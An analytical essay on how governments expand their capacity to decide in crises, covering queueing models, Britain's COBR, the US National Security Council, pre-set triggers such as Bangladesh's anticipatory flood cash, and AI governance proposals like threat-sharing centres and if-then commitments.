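# Expanding a Government's Capacity to Decide in a Crisis: Delegation, Task Forces and War Cabinets

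## What decision bandwidth is and how a government runs out of it

Decision bandwidth is the number of consequential decisions an institution can make in a given time at an acceptable quality. Few people in government need to know this number in ordinary times, because problems arrive slowly enough for ministers and officials to take them in turn, and delaying a decision by a fortnight usually does little harm. In a war, an epidemic or a financial panic, questions arrive faster than the usual people can answer them well. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in a crisis*, a guide for British civil servants, similarly defines a crisis as an emergency that has grown until it overwhelms the existing systems.

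Governments have responded to such overloads by keeping permanent crisis centres, writing plans in advance, handing power to small war cabinets, letting subordinates decide, recruiting outsiders in a hurry and, lately, trying AI tools. Some researchers argue that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, which would make the subject more important. But the way governments become overloaded is not new, and it also occurs in routine parts of government.

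### Load, capacity and the bottleneck

Britain's asylum system is one of these. Load is the rate at which cases needing a decision arrive. In 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, received 82,000 new asylum applications (*The UK's asylum backlog*, Cuibus, Walsh and Sumption, 2026). Its roughly 2,000 caseworkers each made about 13 decisions per quarter, and the ministry made 108,000 initial decisions over the year. Utilization is load divided by capacity, here 82,000 divided by 108,000, or about 76%. Because the ministry decided more cases than it received, and another 16,000 applications were withdrawn, the backlog fell by almost half, to 49,000.

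Latency is the time from a problem becoming visible to a decision taking effect. Most people who applied in the first half of 2025 had a first answer within six months, compared with 5% at the worst point between 2021 and 2023.

However, most applicants whom the Home Office refuses go on to appeal, so for many the first decision is not final. The courts received almost 63,000 asylum appeals in 2025 and decided 26,000, and the backlog nearly doubled to 80,000. The bottleneck had moved from caseworkers to judges. Although the Home Office was making first decisions much faster, around 107,000 asylum seekers were still living on government support at the end of the year, close to the record.

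### Where a decision gets stuck

A government decision passes through noticing, analysis, deliberation, authorization and execution. These stages run in series, so the slowest sets the pace, and it can be any of the five.

How quickly a government notices a change depends on how often it collects data. Before the pandemic, Britain's transport department collected figures on bus travel outside London once a quarter, which was too infrequent to show whether people were obeying a lockdown. The Institute for Government recounts that officials got hourly estimates by arranging to use a ticketing company's data. Analysis was the weak stage in the energy price shock of 2022. The government had no complete dataset of household incomes, so it could not target support at those who needed it, and its schemes cost about 1.3% of annual GDP over six months. Execution limited Covid testing early in the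 pandemic. The health secretary's target of 100,000 tests a day increased laboratory capacity, but officials gave little attention to collecting samples and returning results.

Slow deliberation is harder to spot because meetings continue. Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, criticised the pace of the government's early response and called February 2020 "a lost month", in remarks quoted in RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025). Modelling for the inquiry suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. That figure is a counterfactual estimate, but infections clearly multiply while ministers deliberate. Delay also reduced the government's options. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the inquiry found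 that voluntary measures before 16 March might have avoided a mandatory lockdown altogether.

The clearest recent example of an authorization bottleneck began in June 2025, when Kristi Noem, then US secretary of homeland security, ordered that she personally approve every grant and contract above $100,000. Her department includes the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which routinely spends far more than that on a single item after a disaster. FEMA's existing reviews stayed in place, so her approval added a step. In March 2026 the Senate Homeland Security Committee minority staff published an analysis of 1,062 FEMA spending requests from a tracker supplied by whistleblowers. By 8 September 2025 Noem had approved about 13% of them, after an average of three weeks. Over the roughly thirteen weeks since her order, requests arrived at an average of more than 80 a week and she approved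 about 11 a week.

The staff work for the opposition party, and the department rejected their findings. The Fiscal Times, in *Noem's Spending Reviews Have Delayed Disaster Aid* (2026), quoted a spokesperson who denied that there was any systemic delay or any evidence of a three-week average wait. The average probably understates the delay, because it leaves out requests that were still waiting. The dates of some individual requests are also hard to reconcile with the department's denial. FEMA's request to extend a disaster call-centre contract reached the department on 3 July 2025, the day before flash floods killed 138 people in central Texas, and the secretary signed it on 10 July. According to press reports, FEMA answered only 15,000 of 55,000 calls from survivors between 6 and 10 July, though the department disputed this too.

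Hiring more analysts would not have helped those callers, because finished requests would have reached the secretary sooner only to wait on her desk. Some officials apparently got around the rule, since contracts priced at $99,999 reportedly multiplied. Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, rescinded the rule on 1 April 2026, when about $2.2 billion was awaiting approval. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process* (2026) that the money was still unlikely to flow quickly, because a government shutdown had left FEMA's disaster fund running low.

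### Deutsch's four quantities

The political scientist Karl Deutsch offered a more general account of how governments fall behind in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). He borrowed it from control engineering, and pointed out that the word "government" itself comes from a Greek root for the art of the steersman. In his picture a government pursues a moving target. It learns how far off it is, corrects its course, and learns again. Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, quotes his definitions of the four quantities on which success depends:

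- Load is the extent and speed of the changes in the target's position.
- Lag is the time between receiving information about the target and carrying out the matching step.
- Gain is the amount by which behaviour actually changes with each corrective step.
- Lead is the distance between the target's accurately predicted position and the position from which the last signals came.

In Deutsch's account, more load or lag always lowers the chance of success, and more lead always raises it. Lead can make up for lag: a government that can foresee a flood three days ahead can spend two of them deciding. Gain helps only up to a point, because a large correction that arrives late may overshoot. Something like this happened in the asylum system. The justice ministry approved extra judges for the Upper Tribunal, which hears further appeals, to cope with a 2023 law. According to the National Audit Office's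 *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025), the policy then changed and the tribunal did not need them, though the ministry moved some of that capacity to the lower tribunal.

Deutsch's lag is close to latency as defined above, and he divided it into parts that resemble the stages of a decision. He asked how long policymakers take to notice a new situation, how much longer they take to decide, how much delay consultation adds, and how long officials and citizens take to change their habits once orders reach them. His load differs slightly from the one used here because it measures change in the situation, whereas ours counts the decisions the government has to make as a result.

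Load and lag are defined as separate quantities, but in a real office lag rises as load increases. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how steep the rise is.

### The simplest queue

Suppose that one decider can settle 50 decisions a week on average and takes them in order of arrival. The mean time that a decision spends in the system, waiting and handling together, is

mean time = 1 / (capacity − load).

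In the long run, the probability of having *n* + 1 decisions in hand is *u* times the probability of having *n*, where *u* is utilization, so the average number in hand is *u*/(1 − *u*). By Little's law, the average number in any stable queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time spent there. Dividing *u*/(1 − *u*) by the arrival rate, which is the load, therefore gives the formula for the mean time.

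| Load per week | Utilization | Average number in hand | Mean time in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 4 | 0.1 week |
| 45 | 90% | 9 | 0.2 week |
| 49 | 98% | 49 | 1 week |

In every row, handling a decision takes 0.02 of a week on average, and the rest of the delay is waiting. Going from 45 to 49 decisions a week adds less than a tenth to the work but makes the average delay five times as long, because decisions arrive in bunches. A decider who has a quiet Monday cannot save the spare hours for Thursday, and near full utilization there are few quiet hours in which to clear a backlog. About one decision in twenty takes more than three times the mean, which at 49 decisions a week is over three weeks. At 51 a week, the queue keeps growing.

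The same steepness makes small improvements at the bottleneck valuable. With the load still at 49, raising capacity from 50 to 52 cuts the mean time from a week to a third of a week.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that decisions arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary in a particular way (many short, a few very long), that there is one decider, and that nobody jumps the queue or gives up. Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. For example, governments put urgent matters first, which shortens the wait for those matters and lengthens it for everything else.

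The queueing model also describes long-run averages, which is a more serious limit. If 49 decisions a week arrive and the government can settle 50, a queue that starts empty takes years to reach its average, longer than many crises last. For a short, severe overload, simple subtraction is a better guide. If 80 decisions a week arrive for four weeks and the government can settle 50, it ends the month with 120 outstanding. When the load drops back to 40, clearing them takes another twelve weeks.

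The formula's biggest omission is quality, because it counts a careless decision as equal to a good one. Cuibus and colleagues report that 76% of sampled asylum decisions met the Home Office's own quality standards in 2021/22, but only 52% did in 2023/24. Over the same period, the ministry was rushing to clear its backlog and had relaxed its recruitment. The National Audit Office found that some of the recruits were ill-suited to complex cases, which seems to have created further work for the tribunals. In the year to May 2025, 42% of sampled decisions still had significant or fail-grade errors.

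Bad decisions add to the load when they have to be taken again. In the queue formula, a capacity of 50 decisions a week and a load of 40 give a mean time of a tenth of a week. If one decision in five comes back, and the retaken ones are no more reliable, the true load is 40/0.8, or 50. That equals capacity, so the queue grows without limit. Delay can also create work. An asylum seeker who waits for years may form a family or see conditions change at home, and either can alter the right answer. The 39% of appeals that succeeded in 2025 is therefore not a clean measure of how often the first decision was wrong.

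Decisions also interact in ways that a queue of separate items cannot represent. Closing schools raises questions about exams, childcare and hospital staffing, so one decision creates several more, and the answers have to fit together. A government's capacity to decide can also fall as the pressure rises. The Institute for Government warns that when crisis meetings become too frequent or reporting too heavy, teams end up serving the crisis management process instead of running the response.

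### Ways to relieve an overload

A government short of bandwidth can decide earlier, lower down, in parallel or faster, or it can reduce the load. Deciding earlier moves work from the peak to a quieter month, which depends on what Deutsch called lead. Deciding lower down relieves the bottleneck, as Mullin did when he gave up signing off on spending above $100,000. It can also remove a useful check. By the department's own estimate, Noem's reviews had saved about $50 million a day.

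A government can make decisions in parallel by adding people to make them. If two people who can each make 50 decisions a week split a weekly load of 49 equally, the mean time to a decision falls from a week to about 0.04 of a week, provided the decisions are separable and the second person is as good as the first. The Home Office doubled its caseworkers in a year, to 2,500 at the start of 2024, but new caseworkers reportedly need 12 to 18 months to become fully productive.

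Deciding faster lets the same people make more decisions. In a 2022 pilot in Leeds, simplified procedures raised output from 1.3 to 2.7 asylum decisions per caseworker per week. How much harm this does depends on which steps officials cut. Britain's Bounce Back Loan scheme for small businesses launched within two weeks of being proposed in 2020, and officials produced no fraud assessment until after the launch. The government estimates that this omission cost between £3.3 billion and £7.7 billion.

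A government can reduce the load by declining to decide some things or by settling them in bulk. Ireland settled cases in bulk in 2022, when it granted status to every applicant who had waited two years or more for an asylum decision. That cleared part of the queue at once, but nobody examined those claims in full.

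## Keeping a permanent crisis centre

A government that waits until a crisis to plan its response spends the first days finding staff and working out who has the authority to decide. A permanent crisis centre does that work in advance. It keeps people on call at all hours and has an agreed way of combining reports from many departments into one account of events. Its staff also know how to put a question to ministers the same day.

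A written crisis plan does not ensure that there are staff to carry it out. Northern Ireland had trained more than 800 civil servants to run its crisis arrangements in case the UK left the European Union without a deal. It activated those arrangements for Covid on 16 March 2020. Only one person had volunteered to run the coordination hub by the next day, and the hub did not start work until 26 March, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the Covid inquiry's report on political decision-making.

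### How COBR works

Britain's centre is COBR, short for the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The name also refers to the meetings that ministers hold there and the staff who support them. *The Amber Book* (2025), the first major rewrite of the UK government's crisis manual since 2010, sets out the current rules, which sort emergencies into three tiers.

| Tier | Who leads | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
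| Local | Emergency services, councils and health bodies | Mostly local consequences, little disruption elsewhere |
| Lead department | The ministry responsible for the subject | One sector badly hit, or several affected; local bodies need central help |
| COBR | The Cabinet Office, with ministers deciding together | National, spreading effects that exceed what the lead department can coordinate |

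Most emergencies stay in the local tier. When one moves up, the bodies below keep their responsibilities. During a COBR response, for example, the lead department still supplies the expertise and most of the practical means of acting. The Treasury leads on disruption to financial services. For floods, the environment ministry leads the response and the local government ministry leads the recovery. The Cabinet Office takes charge of the very largest emergencies, which the manual calls whole-of-system crises.

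Between crises, a team of "watchkeepers" monitors public sources around the clock. The Cabinet Office also tracks emerging risks over the next six weeks and circulates a classified assessment of the next six months. This monitoring is an attempt to gain what Deutsch called lead. The prime minister's office decides whether to activate COBR, on advice from the Cabinet Office and the lead department. When they are in doubt, the Amber Book favours activating and standing down later. That seems sensible for any one incident, since an unnecessary meeting takes a few hours and a late one may do much more harm. It is less clearly sensible as a habit, because every activation takes the same senior people away from other work.

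COBR has no fixed membership. Officials usually meet first to identify what ministers need to decide. Attendees must be able to commit their department's resources without first seeking permission, and decisions made at ministerial meetings bind the whole government. Between those meetings, the senior official in charge of the response can make interim decisions.

Everyone works from a single document, the Commonly Recognised Information Picture, which sets out the main facts, trends and upcoming decisions. A typical day runs like this:

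- The COBR staff hold a short meeting at the start of the day.
- Departments send in their reports an hour later, and the staff issue the picture an hour after that.
- Officials meet in the third hour.
- Departments report again in the fifth hour, and the staff issue a second picture in the sixth.
- Ministers meet in the seventh hour.

Ministers therefore work from reports that are about two hours old, which is fast for a government. But a question that just misses their meeting waits until the next day, unless the official in charge can settle it or somebody calls an extra meeting. The staff also need to check the reports, since one wrong figure in a shared picture misleads every department. The situation team is supposed to challenge departments whose numbers differ from what planners expected.

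### The floods of 2007

It is hard to test whether activating COBR improves a response, because no two crises are the same, but two floods in England in 2007 allow a rough comparison. The government did not activate COBR in late June, when floods struck Hull and South Yorkshire, but did so in late July, when floods hit Gloucestershire and the Thames valley. Michael Pitt, who reviewed both for the government, judged that national coordination worked better in July. His final report, *Learning Lessons from the 2007 Floods* (2008), recommended that the government always activate its central crisis machinery when it expects severe flooding over a wide area.

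However, COBR was not the only difference between the two months. By July, officials had the experience of a major flood only four weeks earlier. Different ministers were also in charge, because Gordon Brown had replaced Tony Blair as prime minister on 27 June, two days after the worst of the June rain. The July floods knocked out a water treatment works that served about 350,000 people, which gave more departments a reason to take part. This arguably made July the harder case, so the better coordination is some evidence that COBR helped. But comparing two floods cannot separate the effect of COBR from that of recent experience, or show how COBR would cope with a crisis that lasts for months.

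### Covid and the long crisis

At the start of 2020, the health department led the UK government's response to Covid, and Matt Hancock, the health secretary, chaired COBR. Hallett called the lead-department model "fatally flawed" for a crisis that needed action from every part of government. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, began chairing COBR in early March, but she thought he should have been doing so by 18 February at the latest.

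By then, senior officials doubted that COBR alone could "bear the weight of the whole-of-government effort". Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, described concerns that the wrong people were in the room and several groups were having the same conversation. The government had no structure ready for a long crisis and had to design one while infections were multiplying.

The government first tried four Ministerial Implementation Groups, set up on 16 March, for health, public services, the economy and international matters. Each could decide on behalf of the whole government, while Johnson oversaw strategy at a daily 9.15 meeting. In queueing terms, the government had gone from one decider to four, but it gained less than this suggests, partly because the subjects overlapped and the groups took up each other's work.

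Another problem was that each group had to hold departments to account, including the one run by its own chair. Munira Mirza, who ran the prime minister's policy unit, worried in March that the health department was overwhelmed. With Hancock chairing the health group, there was little opportunity to question the department's work on ventilators and protective equipment. The groups also did little to relieve the prime minister. Johnson told the inquiry that they were an attempt to delegate, but that many decisions were so difficult and sensitive that they came to him in the end.

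MacNamara and Martin Reynolds, Johnson's principal private secretary, reviewed the arrangements in May and recommended replacing the four groups with two cabinet committees. The Covid-19 Operations Committee, usually chaired by the minister Michael Gove, first met on 29 May. The Covid-19 Strategy Committee, chaired by Johnson, first met on 4 June. A taskforce in the Cabinet Office prepared the papers and agendas for both. The committees divided the work by kind of decision instead of by subject, with the Strategy Committee setting the direction and the Operations Committee overseeing delivery. A chair from outside the health department could also question the department's performance more freely.

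Hallett concluded that the two committees, which lasted until September 2022, worked better than the four groups. I think this is likely but not proven.

The evidence is largely testimony from ministers and officials who worked in the system, and by the summer they also had several months of experience. Better committees did not guarantee timely decisions either. By late September 2020, both committees had been running for about four months. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, a short "circuit breaker" lockdown then or in early October might have shortened or avoided England's second national lockdown.

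The new system also involved fewer people in decisions. The taskforce arranged for Johnson to discuss decisions with a few ministers and scientific advisers before the formal committees met. MacNamara thought that its officials were in effect advocating a course of action for the committees to approve, which bypassed the usual cabinet process. The inquiry found that the full Cabinet was often sidelined. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also lost some access. The Institute for Government pointed out that their leaders had joined COBR and the implementation groups in the early months, which helped the four governments coordinate, but that this cooperation began to weaken by late spring.

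### Planning the handover from COBR

The Amber Book now makes the two-committee model the starting point for planning for long, whole-of-system crises. COBR should typically run for no more than three to four weeks. The manual's reasoning resembles the previous section's argument about utilization. Prolonged use of COBR restricts "senior decision-making bandwidth", which leaves the government less able to respond to a second crisis, and it takes staff away from looking for new risks. If two crises coincide, the government can run them through one structure or two, but many of the same ministers may have to serve both.

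Early in the response, the official in charge should therefore define the conditions for standing COBR down. Many problems can then go back to the lead department, sometimes with extra staff. If no existing structure is adequate, the prime minister sets up a strategy committee and an operations committee, with a taskforce in the Cabinet Office to support them. In 2020 the government took more than ten weeks to move from the four implementation groups to this arrangement, and a design prepared in advance might have saved much of that time.

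Hallett asked for something similar but firmer in November 2025. In recommendation 10, she said that pandemic plans should specify the handover from COBR to two groups, a strategy group that would decide on major steps such as lockdowns and an operational group. The plans should also expressly provide for the full Cabinet to be involved and make a minister responsible for representing vulnerable people. In recommendation 12, she called for a central taskforce in each of the four nations, with its procedures and key jobs worked out beforehand.

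The UK government (2026) replied in March that it "broadly agrees" with the inquiry's recommendations. It explicitly accepted recommendation 11, on who should stand in for a prime minister unable to work. It answered recommendations 10 and 12 mainly by describing what it had already done. It had drafted operating plans for a pandemic taskforce and tested parts of them in a national exercise, and it promised to involve the minister for women and equalities. But the prime minister of the day will still choose the committees, and the government made no commitment on the role of the full Cabinet in its answer to recommendation 10. Some flexibility is reasonable, since the next crisis may not resemble Covid, but it also allows a future prime minister to set the design aside and improvise again.

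### The US National Security Council

Unlike COBR, the US National Security Council (NSC) works year-round, on long-term policy as well as emergencies. The National Security Act of 1947 created it to advise the president on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy. The president chairs it and makes the decisions.

Since 1989, presidents have kept roughly the same tiers of committees beneath the council. Working groups of officials handle particular regions or subjects. The deputies committee, made up of the second-ranking people from each department, does much of the day-to-day work in a crisis. The principals committee consists of cabinet secretaries and other top officials, and meets without the president. Each tier should settle what it can and pass up the rest, so that only a small fraction of the decisions reach the president. Staff in the White House Situation Room, which dates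 from 1961, keep watch around the clock.

The NSC's staff prepare these meetings and check that departments carry out the decisions. The staff grew from a small group of policy aides under President Kennedy to about 400 people, including support staff, under President Obama. In 2016 Congress capped the policy staff at 200. In May 2025, during President Trump's second term, Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser, put more than 100 staff on leave. Press reports at the time said that the staff had numbered over 300 under President Biden.

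The case for a small White House staff is that departments already have the experts, and that a large staff creates meetings and second-guesses the people who have to do the work. But somebody has to notice when two departments are working at cross purposes, and neither department is well placed to see it. Cutting the staff saves time if departments then settle more between themselves. If they still bring their disputes to the White House, fewer people have to prepare the same number of decisions, and an adviser who also runs the State Department could easily delay them. Outsiders cannot easily tell which has happened, because most of this work is secret.

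### Decisions drift upward and reports pile up

A centre with good information and direct access to the leader tempts the leader's staff to intervene in details. Robert Gates, defence secretary under Presidents Bush and Obama, complained in his memoir *Duty* (2014) about NSC staff who telephoned military commanders directly. The British thresholds may also encourage unnecessary intervention from the centre, because strong interest from Parliament and the media is one of the signs that an emergency belongs in COBR. A minister under pressure might therefore want a COBR meeting even when the lead department is coping.

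The Amber Book offers a partial remedy by having COBR's policy team push back on issues that people lower down should solve. That probably works better on departments than on a prime minister who wants to decide for himself, as Johnson's experience with the implementation groups suggests. Yet the inquiry's main complaint about February 2020 was the opposite, that the response stayed with the health department for too long. Britain made both mistakes within a few weeks, so a general rule to centralize or to delegate would not have been enough. The government needed to take over the decisions that cut across departments and leave the others where they were.

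Reporting is a more mundane burden. Two information pictures a day require two rounds of reports from every department involved, and much of the content must come from people who are also running the response. Local responders are especially likely to be overloaded, since several ministries may ask them for the same figures. To prevent this, the local government ministry acts as their main point of contact and normally sends a liaison officer to the affected area. Fewer updates would reduce the work further but leave ministers with older information. The right frequency depends on how quickly the situation is changing, and the manual allows COBR's staff to adjust the daily timetable accordingly.

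### A proposed centre for AI threats

COBR and the NSC can only share information that the government has, and private companies hold much of the information about advanced AI. This caused trouble in June 2026, after the AI company Anthropic had limited access to its model Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that only a narrow way around the safeguards had prompted the order. The company restored access on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement.

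Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, blamed legal complications, obstacles to sharing information and a lack of standard procedures. Government and industry had improvised the rules without agreeing on the facts. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, does not attribute these problems to the cuts at the NSC. A larger White House staff might have helped with procedure, but it would not have had the company's data.

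Hersman proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center", a permanent body in which intelligence agencies and leading AI companies would exchange classified and commercially sensitive information. Companies would report suspicious users, dangerous outputs and new model capabilities. The government would tell companies what hostile groups are trying to do, to help the companies design better safeguards. The centre would also run classified tests of models and pass on warnings in a crisis. Hersman would begin with biological threats, because existing channels between government and industry mostly deal with cyberattacks. The centre would be based on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from several US agencies.

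Staffing would be difficult. Security clearances take a long time, and Hersman expects the cleared group to remain small and limited to US citizens, although AI companies employ many foreigners. She suggests keeping a core of cleared experts, giving others one-time briefings, and circulating less sensitive versions of reports more widely. Companies and government could share the costs and lend each other staff. Export controls can also make it legally risky for a company to share a finding about weapons, even with good intentions, and competition law limits what rival companies may pool. Removing some of these legal obstacles may require new legislation, which would be slow.

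The proposal is least clear about what happens when the centre finds something alarming. To win the companies' trust, Hersman wants firewalls that stop the government from using shared threat data to punish them. Without such a promise, companies would have good reason to hold back. But the government may also need to restrict a model because of what a company has reported, and the company might well see that as punishment. The proposal does not give the centre the power to take a model down, so in a repeat of June 2026 another part of the government would still have to make that decision.

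## Deciding in advance with playbooks and triggers

A permanent crisis centre helps ministers deliberate quickly once a crisis has begun. Ministers can also do some of the deliberating months or years earlier, when officials have time to consult lawyers and argue about costs, but they will know less about the crisis then than when it arrives.

### Four kinds of preparation

| Instrument | Settled beforehand | Left for the crisis |
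|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The questions to ask | The answers and what to do about them |
| Plan with assigned roles | Who does what, and in which order | Whether and when to start |
| Trigger that prompts a decision | When leaders must meet and choose | The choice |
| Trigger that acts by itself | The condition and the response | Carrying out the response, and stopping it if it was a mistake |

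Officials tend to call all of these "plans" or "playbooks", so a government can easily believe it has decided more than it has. A checklist helps people avoid forgetting something but saves leaders little time. A trigger that acts automatically requires no deliberation or authorization during the crisis. It is therefore the fastest of the four and the most dangerous when the signal is wrong, so it best suits reliable signals and actions that are easy to reverse.

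### The War Book of 1914

The British Government War Book listed the steps each department would take as war approached and the other departments it had to inform. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the prime minister on military planning, compiled it in the few years before the First World War. Officials also drafted telegrams, proclamations and legal orders, so that in the crisis somebody only had to approve and send them. The UK's chief medical officers have similarly written health advice in advance for a national power cut.

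The plan had a precautionary stage and a war stage. On the morning of 29 July 1914, under pressure from Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, the cabinet agreed to begin the precautionary stage. History Today's *Spying for the Kaiser* recounts that the warning quickly went to all naval squadrons, and that the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, crossed Whitehall after lunch to have the army warned too. By half past three the last telegram had gone out and troops were already returning from leave.

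*Code and Cypher Telegrams from Secretary of State*, a list of messages from London to a colonial governor, records how the same plan was carried out overseas. In the first telegram, on 29 July, London told him to adopt the precautionary stage. In another, it told him to arrange an examination service to check ships before they entered port, and on 2 August it ordered him to enforce the service. In later telegrams, London called out the naval reserve, established censorship and warned of an attack before any formal declaration of war, and then announced that war had broken out.

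The cabinet kept the power to start each stage. No German move would trigger the precautionary stage automatically, which seems wise given how much a mistaken mobilization could have provoked. But ministers could agree to precautions without agreeing to fight, and on 29 July they were still divided over whether to fight.

The War Book was much less useful once the war had started. On 5 August, the day after Britain declared war, ministers and generals argued about where to send the army, and some of the officers present had taken no part in the earlier planning. The government also had to improvise its response to a financial panic, keeping the banks shut for three extra days and issuing its own paper money. The planners had also been studying a possible war with Germany for years, an advantage that few of their successors will have.

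### Setting the threshold

In 1914 ministers judged for themselves when to act. A trigger needs a rule, and the simplest one compares the cost of acting with the loss that acting would avert:

act when probability × loss averted > cost of acting.

If acting costs £10 million and would avert a £200 million loss, the government should act when the probability of the crisis exceeds 10/200, or 5%. If acting would avert only half the loss, the threshold rises to 10/100, or 10%. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model.

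A 5% threshold produces many false alarms. If the government acts 20 times when the probability is exactly 5%, it should expect the crisis to follow once. It spends £200 million in total and averts a £200 million loss, so it breaks even, but the public may see nineteen mistakes and one success.

False alarms can also do damage beyond the money spent, since people may ignore the next warning. If each one costs a further £5 million in lost trust, the government should act when

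200*p* > 10 + 5(1 − *p*),

which raises the threshold from 5% to about 7.3%. Nobody can measure lost trust this precisely, but leaving it out means valuing it at nothing.

The government could also wait for a better forecast. Suppose the probability of a crisis is 20%, and spending £10 million now would avert £200 million in losses. Acting now has an expected net benefit of 0.2 × 200 − 10, or £30 million. If the government waits two days, it will know for certain whether the crisis is coming, and will spend the £10 million only if it is. If acting late averts only £100 million, the expected net benefit of waiting is 0.2 × (100 − 10), or £18 million, so the government should act now. If acting late still averts £180 million, the expected net benefit of waiting is £34 million, so it should wait.

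It is often best to split an action in two, with a low threshold for cheap preparations and a higher one for the expensive step. In 1976, after swine flu broke out among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the US government committed itself both to making a vaccine and to giving it to the whole population. More than 40 million people had the injection, but the pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after linking the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticized the government for failing to separate the decision to manufacture from the decision to vaccinate. The false alarm would have cost much less if the government had only stockpiled the vaccine.

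### Paying people before a flood

In July 2020 the United Nations tried a two-step trigger on the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh. Aid agencies normally raise money and assess needs after a flood. This time, according to the Center for Global Development, they had already arranged the money, an action plan, a register of vulnerable households and rules for when and where to act. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Being Early*, describe how it worked:

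- The readiness trigger required a more than 50% chance, with ten days' notice, that the river would exceed a one-in-five-year flow for three days running. Forecasts met this condition on 4 July, and the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, began phoning households to check their details.
- The activation trigger required a five-day forecast of water at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. This happened on 11 July and released the cash.

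WFP sent the first payments on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the main gauge. It sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food, to each of 23,434 households. Anticipation Hub puts the payment at $53 and reports that it was the fastest transfer ever made by the UN emergency fund that financed most of it. WFP did not send the last payments until 30 July, but the conventional response to the same flood began only on 4 August, and in 2019 cash from the fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

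WFP was unwilling to withhold help during a disaster for the sake of an experiment, so the researchers could not assign the money at random. But WFP had time to contract only one mobile-money company, bKash, out of 16 possible digital wallets. The researchers therefore compared recipients with households on the same lists that received nothing because they used a different wallet or had an inactive bKash account.

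The team surveyed more than 9,000 households by phone ten to twelve weeks later. Children in households that had received cash were 3.8% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the previous day, and recipients reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. In a later survey of some of the households, recipients were 52% less likely to recall going a whole day without eating during the flood. That figure depends on memory, and an earlier version of the analysis, summarized in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, put it at 36%. By the second survey, the comparison group had caught up on children's meals and life satisfaction, but adults in recipient households were still eating better.

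These results are good evidence that the cash helped but weaker evidence that deciding in advance did, because the main comparison was of early cash with no cash, rather than with late cash. Pople and colleagues found that the effect on adults' food consumption grew with each day earlier the money arrived before the local peak, but this analysis was exploratory and the delivery dates were not randomized. I still think the earlier payment is probably better, since recipients were more likely to evacuate people and livestock and to buy food beforehand, and money that arrives in October is too late for that.

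The scheme provides little evidence about false alarms, because its trigger fired once and one of the worst floods in decades followed. Conditions for a trigger were also unusually good, since the river has a gauge and a long record of past floods, and the forecasters who supplied the signal did not hand out the money.

### Plans that nobody used, or that fitted another crisis

The US government had a pandemic playbook when Covid arrived. National Security Council staff wrote it in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The 69-page document was mostly a checklist of questions for each stage of an outbreak, with the decisions that might follow and the agencies responsible. It named new coronaviruses as a possible threat. Politico revealed in March 2020 that the Trump administration had not followed it. Officials replied that it was dated and that newer plans had replaced it.

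They were right that the government had newer plans. But when there are several plans, officials must first decide which to use, and in Crimson Contagion, a 2019 exercise on pandemic influenza, federal agencies were unsure who was in charge. The playbook also had no automatic trigger, so its questions about protective equipment could only help if somebody senior chose to ask them in January. It is therefore hard to know how much difference the playbook would have made to an administration reluctant to act.

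Britain's plan failed for a different reason. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza and assumed that stopping the spread of a new virus would be impossible. It therefore focused on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. It made little provision for mass testing and contact tracing, and did not work through what a lockdown would involve. In her first report, in 2024, Hallett concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that ministers had virtually abandoned the strategy when Covid arrived.

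Planning for a named disease can make sense, because a plan for everything would be too vague to assign anyone a task. A reasonable compromise is to plan around capabilities that many crises need, such as testing at scale, and to list the assumptions that would make the plan useless if false. "The virus spreads before symptoms appear" would have been a good entry.

Exercise Cygnus, a large simulation of an influenza pandemic, also tested the 2011 strategy in 2016. It produced 22 recommendations, but the government had completed only eight by June 2020. An exercise may find weaknesses in a plan that no one has the time or money to fix.

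Britain's next full-scale pandemic exercise, Pegasus, took place in autumn 2025. Ministers, the devolved governments and local responders worked through the emergence of a fictional enterovirus, its containment and attempts to limit the damage. Using an enterovirus was an improvement because it made participants plan for something other than influenza. By March 2026 the UK government had also drafted an operating plan for each catastrophic risk it had identified, setting out which structures it would use and how they would make decisions. Exercises like Pegasus are a good way to test whether people know their roles under such plans, but a poor way to test whether ministers would close schools on weak evidence, because no one risks losing their job over a false alarm in an exercise.

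### If-then commitments for AI

AI developers have made promises that work like triggers, called if-then commitments. If a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. METR, which tests AI models, proposed such policies in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic adopted one the same month. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. These commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about whether such a model is coming can still agree on what to do if it arrives.

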